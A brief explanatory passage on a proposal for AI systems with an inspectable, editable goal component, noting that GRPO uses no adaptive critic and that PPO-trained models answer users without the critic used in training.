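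The proposal appeals to some AI safety researchers because it suggests building AI systems with a single component that engineers could inspect, or even edit, to control the system's goals. Current language models do not necessarily have such a component. GRPO does not use an adaptive critic, and although PPO uses one during training, the trained model can answer users without it.
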